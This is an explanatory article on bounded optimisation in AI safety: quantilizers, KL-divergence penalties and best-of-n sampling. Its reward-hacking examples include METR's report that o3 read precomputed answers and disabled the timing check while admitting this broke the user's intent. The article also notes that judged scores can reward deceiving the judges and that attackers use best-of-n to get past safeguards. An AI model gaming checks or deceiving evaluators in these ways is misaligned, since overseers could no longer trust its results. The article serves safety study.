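# Bounded optimisation and the trade-off between capability and safety in AI systems

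## Imitation, maximisation and the ground between them

Bounded optimisation is an approach to AI safety in which a system pursues a measurable goal while staying close to a trusted reference, usually how people would do the same task. It lies between two simpler designs, the maximiser and the imitator. A maximiser takes whatever action it expects to score highest, which can do great harm if the score is imperfect. An imitator copies people and ignores the score, so there is little reason to expect it to get better results than they do. Bounded optimisation is also called "mild" or "soft" optimisation. Developers already routinely use a version of it to train chatbots, penalising a model for drifting too far from the one they started with.

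### The score and what it leaves out

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a task for testing language models. A sales assistant must read the day's emails on the last day of the quarter and record the confirmed sales. The valid sales fall short of the quota, but the emails also contain tempting invalid entries, such as a colleague's sale or a deal at too steep a discount. This section uses the same task as an example, with some invented numbers.

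The *base distribution* gives the probabilities with which a trusted source, usually humans, would take each possible action. Suppose nine salespeople in ten would record only the valid sales and one in ten would slip in a false one; the base distribution is then 0.9 and 0.1. The *proxy score* is the quantity that the designers tell the system to raise, here the recorded total. Say an honest day scores 90 and a padded day 100. The *hidden cost* is the harm that the score leaves out: refunds, a cheated colleague, false accounts. Put it at 60 for the padded day and zero for the honest one. True value is what remains after subtraction:

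V(a) = U(a) − c(a)

where U is the proxy score of action a and c its hidden cost. The honest day is worth 90 and the padded day 40.

In practice nobody can write c down, or they would have put it into the score. But the designers may know something about its average. For example, salespeople left to themselves do not usually ruin the company. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes the central assumption that human demonstrations are adequate, meaning that the average hidden cost of the demonstrated actions stays below some number k. The demonstrations have to convey anything the designers care about but leave out of the score.

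### Why maximising is risky

A maximiser pads the accounts every time, because 100 is more than 90 and its calculation does not include the 60. Better search does not help, because a more capable maximiser considers more actions and is therefore more likely to find any that combine a very high score with a very high hidden cost.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse" once people try to use it as a means of control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four ways this can happen. In the mildest, the measure correlates only imperfectly with the goal, so a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a team that plays less well than its height suggested. In the second, the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the measure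 does not help, just as carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. In the third, an intelligent adversary manipulates the measure. The fourth, "extremal" Goodhart, matters most here. Optimisation pushes the system out of the range where score and value were correlated and into one where they are related quite differently, often with no warning at lower levels of optimisation.

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that points would reflect progress in the race. The program instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets as they reappeared. It did not finish the course,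 and it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high proxy score in a way its designers did not want. This informal definition does not specify how bad the result has to be, or whether a score that never made sense can be "hacked". *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) settles both points using a base policy, which is some existing way of behaving. A score qualifies as a proxy if it correlates with true value across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for that proxy achieves lower true value than the base policy.

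Their traffic simulation illustrates the definition. A few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers. The true aim is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When the cars drive roughly as humans do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Cars optimised for speed alone learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely but left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely. On the true measure, where zero would be perfect, the human-like policy scored about −2,300 and the speed-maximising one about −57,000. Human drivers hardly ever block an on-ramp, so their driving gave little evidence of whether average speed would still be a good proxy when cars did.

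METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is evidence that a system can understand what its designers want and still cheat. METR, which tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast piece of numerical code. The model's program looked up the answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that made the timing accurate. The testers then asked o3 ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Newer models still cheat, at very uneven rates. In reports from November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks at 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

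### Why imitation is safer, and what it gives up

An imitator draws its actions from the base distribution and does no further selection. In the sales example it averages a score of 91 and a hidden cost of 6, for a true value of 85. That is well above the maximiser's 40, and it is exactly what the salespeople deliver. OpenAI listed learning from demonstrations among the possible remedies for the boat: nearly all humans would try to finish the race, so a program that copied them would try too. Human behaviour on METR's own tasks points the same way. The human testers had money riding on their scores and could have cheated, yet the group knew of only one case resembling what the models did. (It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did.)

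Imitation is also special for a theoretical reason. If the score can leave out large benefits as well as large harms, people's average record could look acceptable only because the two cancel. A system that changes the probabilities of their actions might then keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey proves that in this setting every strategy other than exact imitation can turn out arbitrarily badly, however good the demonstrations were. Guarantees for anything between imitation and maximisation therefore need a further assumption, usually that the effects the score leaves out are mostly harmful.

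An imitator is, to a first approximation, no better at a task than the people it copies, because it makes each choice with the same probability as they would. It may still work faster than they do, it does not tire, and its owner can run a thousand at once. It also inherits human faults, so if the people it copies pad the accounts one day in ten, it will too.

A system between imitation and maximisation would ideally keep most of the gain and most of the safety. This is difficult because unusual, high-scoring actions include both good and harmful ones. A resourceful salesperson might ring a customer who had gone quiet and close a genuine order before midnight. That day has no hidden cost, but it scores 100, the same as the forgery. A system that favours high scores will therefore do more of both. How strongly it can favour them before the forgeries outweigh the genuine orders depends on how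 common each is in human behaviour and how bad the forgeries are.

The idea took its present form in 2015 and 2016. Theorists often modelled an ideal agent as an expected-utility maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest average payoff. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the example of such an agent trading on the stock market with no regard for whether it caused a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, picks at random among the best-scoring human-like actions. MIRI's *New paper* announcement presented it as a "compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer". The index page *Quantilization* dates Taylor's first forum post on it to 28 September 2015, and a second post, which links it to Goodhart's law, to 9 January 2016. The wiki entry *Mild optimization* illustrates the broader aim with an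 AI that paints one car pink on request and then stops. Capping the goal at one car is not enough, because a maximiser would still spend any amount of effort to raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

### Measuring the distance from human behaviour

The *density ratio* measures how close the system's behaviour is to what people do. For a given action, it is s/p, where s is the probability that the system takes the action and p is the action's probability under the base distribution of human behaviour. If the designers push the sales assistant towards higher scores until it pads the accounts half the time, then s for padding the accounts is 0.5.

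| Action | People (p) | System (s) | Density ratio (s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record valid sales only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Add a false sale | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |

The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the system's own actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat:

KL(s‖p) = 0.5 × ln 0.56 + 0.5 × ln 5 = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

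It is zero when the system behaves exactly like the base distribution and positive otherwise. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average of the squared density ratio under the base distribution, minus one:

χ²(s‖p) = 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² − 1 = 1.78

KL and chi-squared differ in how they treat actions that people rarely take. Suppose only one salesperson in a hundred would add a false sale, but the system still does so half the time. The density ratio for padding rises from 5 to 50, while KL only triples, to 1.61 nats, and chi-squared rises to 24.3. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the KL penalty grows linearly with the logarithm of the ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially with that logarithm. They therefore argue that chi-squared guards better against reward hacking than KL, which is commonly used in language-model training.

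KL is also not symmetric, and the order matters for safety. KL(s‖p) averages over what the system does, while KL(p‖s) averages over what people do. If no salesperson would ever forge a customer's signature, but the system does so one day in a hundred and otherwise behaves just like people, then KL(s‖p) is infinite because the density ratio for forgery has a zero denominator. KL(p‖s) is only 0.01 nats, even though forgery is the behaviour to worry about. Human behaviour doesn't show how harmful an action would be if humans never take it, and Carey shows that there is no lower bound on the performance of a system that takes such an action with any nonzero probability.

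In the opposite case, a system never pads the accounts, although one person in ten does. KL(s‖p) is then only 0.11 nats, while KL(p‖s) is infinite. A designer who used the reversed measure, KL(p‖s), would give the system an infinite penalty for dropping a human fault and almost none for adding a new one.

### Two meanings of "safe"

People who call a human-like system safe may be making either of two claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

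One is a bound on expected harm relative to humans. If no action has a density ratio s(a)/p(a) above R, and hidden cost is never negative, then the system's average hidden cost is at most R times the human average. The system's average is the sum of s(a) × c(a) over all actions, which equals the sum of p(a) × [s(a)/p(a)] × c(a), and replacing each bracket with R cannot lower the total. In the sales example, R is 5, the human average is 6 and the system's average is 30, which is the limit. The bound holds for every non-negative hidden cost, including ones nobody has thought of. But because the limit is a multiple of the human average, it is reassuring only if that average is small.

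The other claim is that the system resembles humans, in that an observer would find its actions ordinary. This is weaker than it sounds. Suppose people take an action with catastrophic hidden consequences once in a million decisions, while the system takes it once in a thousand and otherwise acts just as people do. The KL divergence is 0.006 nats, and someone who watched a hundred decisions would most likely see nothing odd, yet the expected harm from that action is a thousand times the human level. The chi-squared divergence is about 1, so it is much more sensitive to the difference.

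Resemblance can also be misleading when small departures add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues compared a reference controller with one optimised for a proxy that put weight on the cost of insulin. The optimised controller's doses were only a little lower at any given moment, but over time the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

A system's expected harm can be bounded even if the system doesn't look human. A system that acts only in ways one person in a hundred would act can seem quite unlike a typical person. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is 4.6 nats, but its expected hidden cost is at most a hundred times the human average. That limit may be acceptable for a task in which people almost never do damage, but it would not be for driving, where ordinary people already kill one another at a steady rate.

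## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the best human-like actions

A quantilizer picks at random from the fraction q of actions people might take that have the highest proxy scores, where designers choose q between 0 and 1. At q = 0.01, for example, it picks from the top 1%. Taylor proved that this puts a limit on expected harm, and that no other rule gets a higher score within the same limit. Both proofs assume that the effects the score leaves out are harms rather than benefits, so their practical value depends on how often that is true.

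### The procedure

A quantilizer makes a decision in four steps:

1. Take the base distribution over the possible actions or plans.
2. Work out the expected proxy score of each one and sort them from best to worst.
3. Go down the list from the top, adding up the human probabilities, and stop when the total reaches q.
4. Pick one of the actions passed on the way, each with its human probability divided by q.

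If the last action added would take the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits counts. In the sales example, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 starts with the padded day, which contributes 0.1 because one salesperson in ten would do the same. The honest day fills the remaining 0.1, so the system chooses each half the time. This is the same assistant as in the earlier example, where the density ratio for padding was 5.

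At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions people would sometimes take.

The fraction q is a share of human behaviour, not of the number of possible actions. If a million outlandish plans together account for a billionth of what people do, they take up only a billionth of the list, however well they score. MIRI gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by making some other terminal illness more common. Hardly anyone would propose that plan, so the system is very unlikely to choose it, even if it gets the top score.

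A designer could draw 10,000 actions from a model of human behaviour, score them all and choose at random among the best 100. (Drawing 100 and taking the single best is an approximation that takes less computation.) The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/q, so at q = one in a billion each decision would take billions of samples, and the designer would need a search method that still preserved the human probabilities. The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than a practical one.

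### The limit on harm

The limit follows from the last step of the procedure. With p for the human probabilities and s for the quantilizer's, as before, actions above the cut have s(a) = p(a)/q, the action at the cut has at most that, and everything below has zero. The density ratio is therefore never more than 1/q. As explained earlier, a cap on the density ratio also caps expected hidden cost, provided that hidden cost is never negative:

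E_s[c] ≤ (1/q) E_p[c]

where E_s and E_p are averages over what the quantilizer does and over what people do. So the expected hidden cost is at most ten times the human average at q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times at q = 0.01.

The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful. Demski and Garrabrant compare the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten one. An apple taken at random will almost certainly be good, even if nobody inspects any of them, but someone who searches as hard as possible for an extreme apple may end up choosing only among bad ones.

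A quantilizer reaches the limit only if all the hidden harm comes from actions in the top fraction q. This is true in the sales example, where only the padded day has a hidden harm. If hidden harm were unrelated to score, the quantilizer would do no more harm on average than people do.

Subtracting the limit from the average score gives a guaranteed true value. If people's average hidden cost is at most k, the guarantee is

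E_s[V] ≥ E_s[U] − k/q

where U is the proxy score and V the true value. For the sales assistant this comes to 95 − 6/0.2 = 65, whereas plain imitation gives 91 − 6 = 85. Here quantilizing is a mistake, because it gains 4 points of score at the price of 24 points of harm. The theorem limits how bad a quantilizer can be, but does not ensure that it beats the people it learned from.

### Why no other rule does better

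Suppose the designers require expected hidden cost to be at most 1/q times the human average, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be. Taylor showed that no policy meeting this requirement has a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

Under the requirement, every density ratio must be at most 1/q. If a rule takes some action more than 1/q times as often as people do, and that action is the only one with a hidden cost, then the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times the human average. Such a rule fails the requirement because the designers have to allow for any pattern of costs.

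The remaining problem is to get the highest average score when each action a can have probability at most p(a)/q and the probabilities must add up to one. The solution is to give the best action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches one, which is what a quantilizer does. Any other rule within these limits leaves some probability on a worse action while a better one is still below its limit, so shifting that probability to the better action would raise the average score.

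Varying q therefore gives the best available trade-offs between expected score and the guaranteed limit on harm. *When to use quantilization* (2019), a forum post by Carey, credits this point to the researcher Vanessa Kosoy. A designer who wants a higher score has to accept a higher limit on harm or learn more about which actions are harmful. For example, a designer who knew that forged signatures were the main danger could forbid them and do better than the theorem allows, because the theorem assumes that only the average harm is known.

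In January 2016, Taylor reached the same rule by a different argument. She assumed that the proxy score estimates true value with an error of at most k on average over ordinary human behaviour, and that an adversary chooses the errors to do as much damage as possible. The best response is then to quantilize at some q, or to do nothing if even the best guarantee is below zero.

The random choice is essential. Carey points out that the published methods for combining imitation with optimisation mostly maximise a weighted sum of the two, and some always take one particular action. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, people take any exact action with probability zero. The density ratio is then infinite, so the possible loss has no limit. A penalty on KL divergence avoids this particular problem, because the best policy under it is itself random.

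### A thousand plans

An invented example shows how score and harm change with q. A firm has 1,000 possible plans, and its staff are equally likely to choose any of them. The plans score 1, 2, 3, up to 1,000. One plan does hidden harm of 1,000 and the others do none, but nobody knows which plan is harmful. The average hidden harm of the staff's choices is therefore 1.

| System | Plans it chooses among | Mean score | Limit on expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
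|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | All 1,000 | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Top 100 | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Top 10 | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximiser | Top 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Moving from imitation to q = 0.1 adds 450 points of score, moving to q = 0.01 adds another 45, and moving to the maximiser adds another 4.5. The gain shrinks tenfold at each step while the limit on harm grows tenfold. The best guarantee is about 956, from a system that chooses among the top 45 plans (q = 0.045), which falls between the two quantilizers in the table.

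The harm the firm should expect depends on where the bad plan ranks. If it scores 300, neither quantilizer will choose it, although the staff would once in a thousand decisions. If it is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, every system in the table has an expected hidden cost of 1, so the firm might as well maximise. Caution helps only if the firm has reason to suspect that harmful plans are concentrated near the top. Extremal Goodhart is one such reason, because the score often stops tracking value among plans that score exceptionally well.

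The best choice of q also depends on how the scores are spread. Carey observes that if every action scores about the same, a designer should imitate, because moving away from human behaviour adds risk and gains nothing. Quantilizing is worthwhile when some actions are fairly common and clearly better than average. Pure maximising is rarely the best choice when k is above zero, because k/q goes to infinity as q approaches zero, and the score would have to rise at least as fast to make up for it.

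### When the score also leaves out benefits

All this assumes that hidden cost is never negative, which means the score may omit harms but never benefits. Carey (2019) drops that assumption and requires only that people's average hidden cost be at most k.

If unseen benefits exist but cannot exceed some known amount b, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, though a weaker one:

E_s[V] ≥ E_s[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q

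The last term is needed because small benefits can conceal a larger harm in the average. Suppose 999 of the firm's plans each do 1 point of unseen good. The remaining plan could then do 1,999 points of harm, and the average hidden cost would still be only 1. With b = 1, the guarantee falls from 940.5 to 931.5 at q = 0.1, and by more under the heavier selection of q = 0.01, from 895.5 to 796.5.

The result is different if unseen harms have a known ceiling and unseen benefits have none. People's average record is then little guide to any particular plan, since an enormous benefit from another plan could be offsetting its harm. The only protection left is the ceiling, which protects a maximiser as well as anyone. If the firm knows that no plan can do more than 30 points of unseen harm, taking the top plan guarantees 970, which no quantilizer can match. If the ceiling is 1,000, the maximiser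 guarantees 0 and the imitator guarantees 499.5. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 is worse than either, because all of its top 100 plans could be harmful at once, for a true value of −49.5. Carey proves that in this setting no rule can guarantee more than the better of maximising and imitating.

If neither harms nor benefits have a ceiling, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Carey proves this by constructing a bad case for any other system, such as the sales assistant. Suppose a padded day does unseen harm of 10x and an honest day does unseen good of about 1.1x, where x can be as large as one likes. Salespeople pad one day in ten, so for them the harm and good cancel out. An assistant that pads every other day loses about 4.4x a day on average, so its losses have no limit. The same construction works against any system that does one thing more often than people do and another less often.

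Which of these settings is realistic depends on the task. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that a fully general autonomous system belongs in the last setting, because its actions can have vast downstream effects, good or bad. Taylor had raised the same worry about "butterfly effects".

For narrower tasks, Carey lists several conditions for quantilizing to be worthwhile. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator has to be enough. The designers have to convey everything important through the score or the demonstrations. The system must not make rare, hugely beneficial accidents less frequent, and the better actions have to score enough above the average to justify the risk. Recording a day's sales could plausibly meet these conditions, but running the company probably could not, because a chief executive's ordinary decisions can have large good or bad consequences that no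 quarterly score will include. In 2019, Carey thought that whether quantilizing is worthwhile for realistic tasks was still an open question that mainly needed experiments.

### Three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, each with a proxy score that a player could exploit. Here, an "action" in the theorems' sense is a whole way of playing. To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked recorded human games by proxy score, kept the top fraction, and trained a neural network to predict the players' moves in those games. The imitator learned from all the recorded games, and the maximiser learned by trial and error to raise the proxy score.

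In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line, and the true score falls by one for every moment it takes. The proxy score was how far right the car was at each moment. The data came from 901 games that the experimenter played by hand. The maximiser learned to stay on the right-hand hill, collecting points for its position, and never went to the finish.

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose true score rewards staying up and moving forward. The proxy was how far the robot leaned forward on average. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 attempts in about four hours (the paper gives their shares as 1,462 and 2,273, which add up to 3,735). In these human games, leaning forward went with better hopping, which made it a reasonable proxy, but the maximiser leaned forward and fell over.

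A known trick in Video Pinball lets a player score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. Carey used data from 380 games in an existing collection of human play, with the in-game score as the proxy. The true score was the in-game score minus a penalty for time spent on the trick. The maximiser used the trick.

Carey tested quantilizers with q at 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The quantilizers achieved a higher true score than the maximiser in all three games, even though the theorems did not guarantee this for Mountain Car or Hopper, where the unseen effects had no upper limit. In Hopper, only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which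 is true of the maximisers but not of the imitators.

The Video Pinball result is the most awkward for the theory because it was the only game that met the theorem's requirement that the trick could only lower the true score. Lowering q did not consistently raise even the proxy score. Carey mentions two sources of error that the theorem ignores: the system sees only a sample of human play, and its network only approximates the behaviour it should copy. A shortage of data probably made both worse. The top hundredth of 380 games is about four games, compared with about 38 in Hopper, and that is very little data for learning pinball. The experiments are good evidence that filtering human demonstrations avoids gross exploitation of a bad score, but weak evidence that it works better than copying people, because it clearly did so in only one game out of three, at one value of q.

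### Setting q

The most direct way to set q is to start from the expected harm the designers will accept. Demski and Garrabrant divide the expected error of the score under the trusted distribution by that amount. If people's average hidden cost is 1 and the firm will tolerate 20, then q = 1/20, and the system chooses at random among the top 50 plans, for a mean score of 975.5. Both numbers are hard to obtain. Nobody can measure hidden cost directly, and if the true average is 3, the firm has accepted an expected harm of up to 60 without knowing it.

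Taylor's "targeted impact" argument describes when a small q might be acceptable. As MIRI summarises it, the designers specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have low impact, without requiring low impact overall, and may then get a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximising. The bound makes this plausible, because even a large multiple of almost no harm is small. If salespeople practically never touch the payroll, an assistant with q = 0.01 will rarely touch it either, even though it pursues sales unusually hard. But this argument covers only the payroll, so the designers must have chosen the right domain.

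*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) left open whether a quantilizing agent could set its own threshold as it interacts with its environment. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2023 that designers could instead calculate the right amount of optimisation from how reliable the score is. They would collect examples of people doing the task well and badly, have people rate the results, and train a model to estimate the spread of possible true values for any plan. Testing the model on examples held back from training would then yield a *generalisation bound*, a ceiling on its average error over ordinary human plans.

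Gillen applies the quantilizer theorem to this error. If a system's density ratios never exceed 1/q, the average of any non-negative quantity, including a suitably defined error, is at most 1/q times its average under human behaviour. For any way of choosing plans, this limits how wrong the model might be about the plans chosen, and so which versions of "true value" remain possible. Gillen's rule picks the way of choosing that does best under the worst of those versions. Moving further from human behaviour makes higher-scoring plans available but also allows more pessimistic versions of true value, and the rule sets the strength of optimisation by balancing the two. A more reliable model allows a smaller q, and so stronger optimisation.

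This is an improvement because it replaces a guess about harm with a quantity that designers can estimate from data. But Gillen illustrated the rule only on toy examples with made-up distributions of value. Theoretical error bounds for neural networks also tend to be loose, and a loose bound restricts the system more than necessary. Gillen cites a bound of 16% on the error of a digit-recognition network whose estimated error was 1.8%.

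Another suggestion is to keep every action whose score is within, say, 10% of the best available, rather than a fixed share of human behaviour. This avoids mediocre choices when good plans are rare, but it gives up the limit on harm. If one strange plan scores 10,000 and everything else scores at most 1,000, only the strange plan qualifies, so the system will always choose it.

### Whether to leave out the very top

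If extreme plans are the dangerous ones, it seems odd that a quantilizer can still choose them. In the May 2023 forum thread *Why don’t quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Alex Altair asked why a quantilizer shouldn't choose an action between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or simply take the one at the 99th.

Under Taylor's assumptions, a system that skips the top ten of the thousand plans and chooses among the next 90 does worse than the ordinary quantilizer on two measures. Its mean score is slightly lower, at 945.5 instead of 950.5, and its density ratio is higher, at 11.1 instead of 10, because it spreads the same probability over fewer plans. Always taking the plan at the 99th percentile is far worse, because that plan's density ratio is 1,000. If it happens to be the harmful one, the firm suffers the full harm every time.

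These comparisons assume that the harm could be anywhere. Gillen replied in the thread that cutting off the top can be right if the score becomes unreliable faster towards the top than Taylor's assumption implies. If the average size of the error is capped, the best policy is always an ordinary quantilizer, but Gillen's rule uses a different error measure and sometimes drops the highest-scoring plans because the estimates of their value are too noisy. If the designers knew exactly how the errors were distributed, they could calculate the best percentile and always take the action at that percentile, without randomness. Gillen warned that the answer can be quite sensitive to small mistakes about the errors.

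### Objections to quantilizers

Demski and Garrabrant object that the acceptable level of risk is "a knob to turn that will seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk", until the system fails, possibly without warning. Suppose the harmful plan in the thousand-plan example is in the top ten. An operator who tries q = 0.1 has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, which would seem a reason to lower q. At q = 0.01 the chance is still 90%, and another success would seem a reason to lower q again.

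The diminishing returns in that example should discourage the operator from choosing among an ever smaller top fraction of plans, but they result from the evenly spaced scores. Where a few plans are worth far more than the rest, as with investments in new companies, the top tenth of plans might average 300, the top hundredth 1,000 and the top thousandth 3,000. Each tenfold reduction in the fraction then adds more than the last, and a firm whose competitors have reduced theirs will find it hard to hold back.

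Gillen thinks that a calculated q is slightly less tempting to tamper with than one chosen by hand, but concedes that any such limit on capability will be tempting to bypass. If the objection is meant to favour maximisers, I think a better reply is that a maximiser already acts like a quantilizer with q set as low as possible. A quantilizer with a fixed q also keeps the same limit on harm however good it becomes at predicting scores, whereas a maximiser gets more dangerous as its search improves. The objection shows that somebody other than the operator ought to control q, but it doesn't show that q is useless.

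Another objection is that if the score reflects human judgement, the top-ranked plans will include ones that people judge too favourably as well as ones that are really good. A quantilizer selects for both. In the worst case, the only way to score highly is to deceive the judges. Then no value of q will help, because the results go from deceptive to mediocre as q increases.

The theorem already allows for much of this, since its limit is calculated as if every overrated plan were at the top. Gillen adds that the designers should use a base distribution of plans whose results people can evaluate, and should set the cut according to how well the score has performed on those plans. Both replies work only if someone has correctly measured the average error on ordinary plans. If the judges also miss harm in everyday behaviour, the designers will underestimate k, and the quantilizer will multiply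 their mistake by up to 1/q.

The hardest limitation to overcome is that some tasks are beyond almost everyone. A commenter in the thread on cutting off the top accepts that a 99th-percentile action is fine for stacking blocks, but not for curing cancer, where the system has to do something that people are very unlikely to do. If one human plan in a million would succeed, q must be about one in a million for the quantilizer to succeed reliably, and the limit on expected harm is then a million times the human average. That would be tolerable only if people attempting the same task did almost no hidden harm.

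## Distance penalties and best-of-n sampling

Quantilizers remain mostly a theoretical tool. Developers who want a higher score without moving far from a base distribution usually either train the system with a penalty for KL divergence or sample several outputs and keep the highest-scoring one. For a normally distributed score, both methods achieve a higher average than a quantilizer with the same KL divergence. But the KL penalty puts no general limit on how much more likely a particular action can become, so disastrous actions that were rare under the base distribution can become common.

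Most of the theory comes from work on language models, where an "action" is a whole reply and the base distribution is the model's behaviour before anyone trained it to score well.

### The KL penalty and its solution

KL-regularised optimisation chooses the system's probabilities s to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(s) = E_s[U] − β KL(s‖p)

Here E_s[U] is the system's average proxy score, as before, and β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. The system has to raise its average score by β points to justify each nat of divergence.

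The best choice of s multiplies each action's base probability by an exponential factor that grows with its score:

s*(a) = p(a) × exp(U(a)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p(a) × exp(U(a)/β) over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call the resulting distribution an exponential tilt of the base distribution.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives U(a) = β ln(s*(a)/p(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for U in J makes the base probabilities cancel, which leaves

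J(s) = β ln Z − β KL(s‖s*)

The term β ln Z does not depend on s, so J is largest when KL(s‖s*) is zero, that is, when s equals s*.

In the sales example, honest days score 90, padded days score 100, and people pad one day in ten. At β = 100 the assistant pads 10.9% of the time, barely more than people do. At β = 4.55 it pads half the time, and at β = 1 it pads 99.96% of the time. The system becomes an imitator as β goes to infinity, because every exponential factor approaches one. As β goes to zero, any difference in score becomes decisive, and the system becomes a maximiser over the actions that people sometimes take.

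*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar adjustable constant in chess and Go programs to control how closely the search follows a model of human moves. If the constant is infinite, the program plays like the human model. As the constant approaches zero, the program picks the move it rates highest.

Some developers cap the KL divergence at a fixed number of nats instead of penalising it, and maximise the average score under that cap. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the unique solution is the same tilted distribution, with β set so that the divergence equals the cap.

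A fixed penalty and a fixed budget can still behave very differently when an action has an unexpectedly high score. Suppose scores are normally distributed across human actions, and the designers pick the β that puts the optimum 2.3 nats from the base distribution. They have overlooked a bug that gives a score ten standard deviations above average to an action people take once in a million times. With β unchanged, the system takes that action 99.5% of the time and its divergence rises to almost 14 nats. With a budget of 2.3 nats, it could take the action at most 20% of the time.

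Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, ran into this problem when training a language model. Once the model found a strategy that scored well enough, the fixed penalty was too small to matter. A penalty large enough to matter also stopped the model from learning, so they switched to a distance budget.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* why language models would need the penalty even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, because any other text would lower its average score. In practice, models trained without the penalty lose fluency and variety.

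They then point out that the tilted distribution has the form of Bayes' rule, in which a prior belief times the strength of the evidence gives an updated belief. The base distribution is the prior and exp(U/β) is the evidence. For example, suppose the score U is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(U/β) is that probability, and the optimum is the base distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise says that a strong penalty makes the update modest, while a very weak one amounts to treating the evidence as "absolute truth".

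A quantilizer also fits this description. It updates on the statement "this action is in the top fraction q", which has likelihood one for actions above the cut and zero for those below. The KL optimum has no such cut and keeps giving more weight to higher scores, so it scores better on average but can also concentrate on a few extreme actions.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. A developer can get either wrong, and the remedies differ. But the view doesn't protect against a bad score. If the score wrongly rewards forged sales, the system correctly updates on false evidence and forges them more often.

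### How best-of-n works

Best-of-n sampling has three steps:

1. Draw n outputs independently from the base distribution.
2. Score each one.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

Best-of-n sampling needs no further training, but it requires n draws from the model for every answer. KL-regularised training takes a lot of computation at the start, after which each answer requires only one draw.

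The density ratio of best-of-n is at most n, because it can return an action only if that action appears among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the action's base probability. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. In the sales example, best-of-2 pads 19% of the time and best-of-7 pads 52%.

A tenfold or hundredfold increase in the chance of a harmful answer can still matter. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note that attackers use best-of-n to get past language models' safeguards. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who draws 1,000 answers and keeps the most harmful one succeeds 63% of the time.

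The usual formula for the method's KL divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

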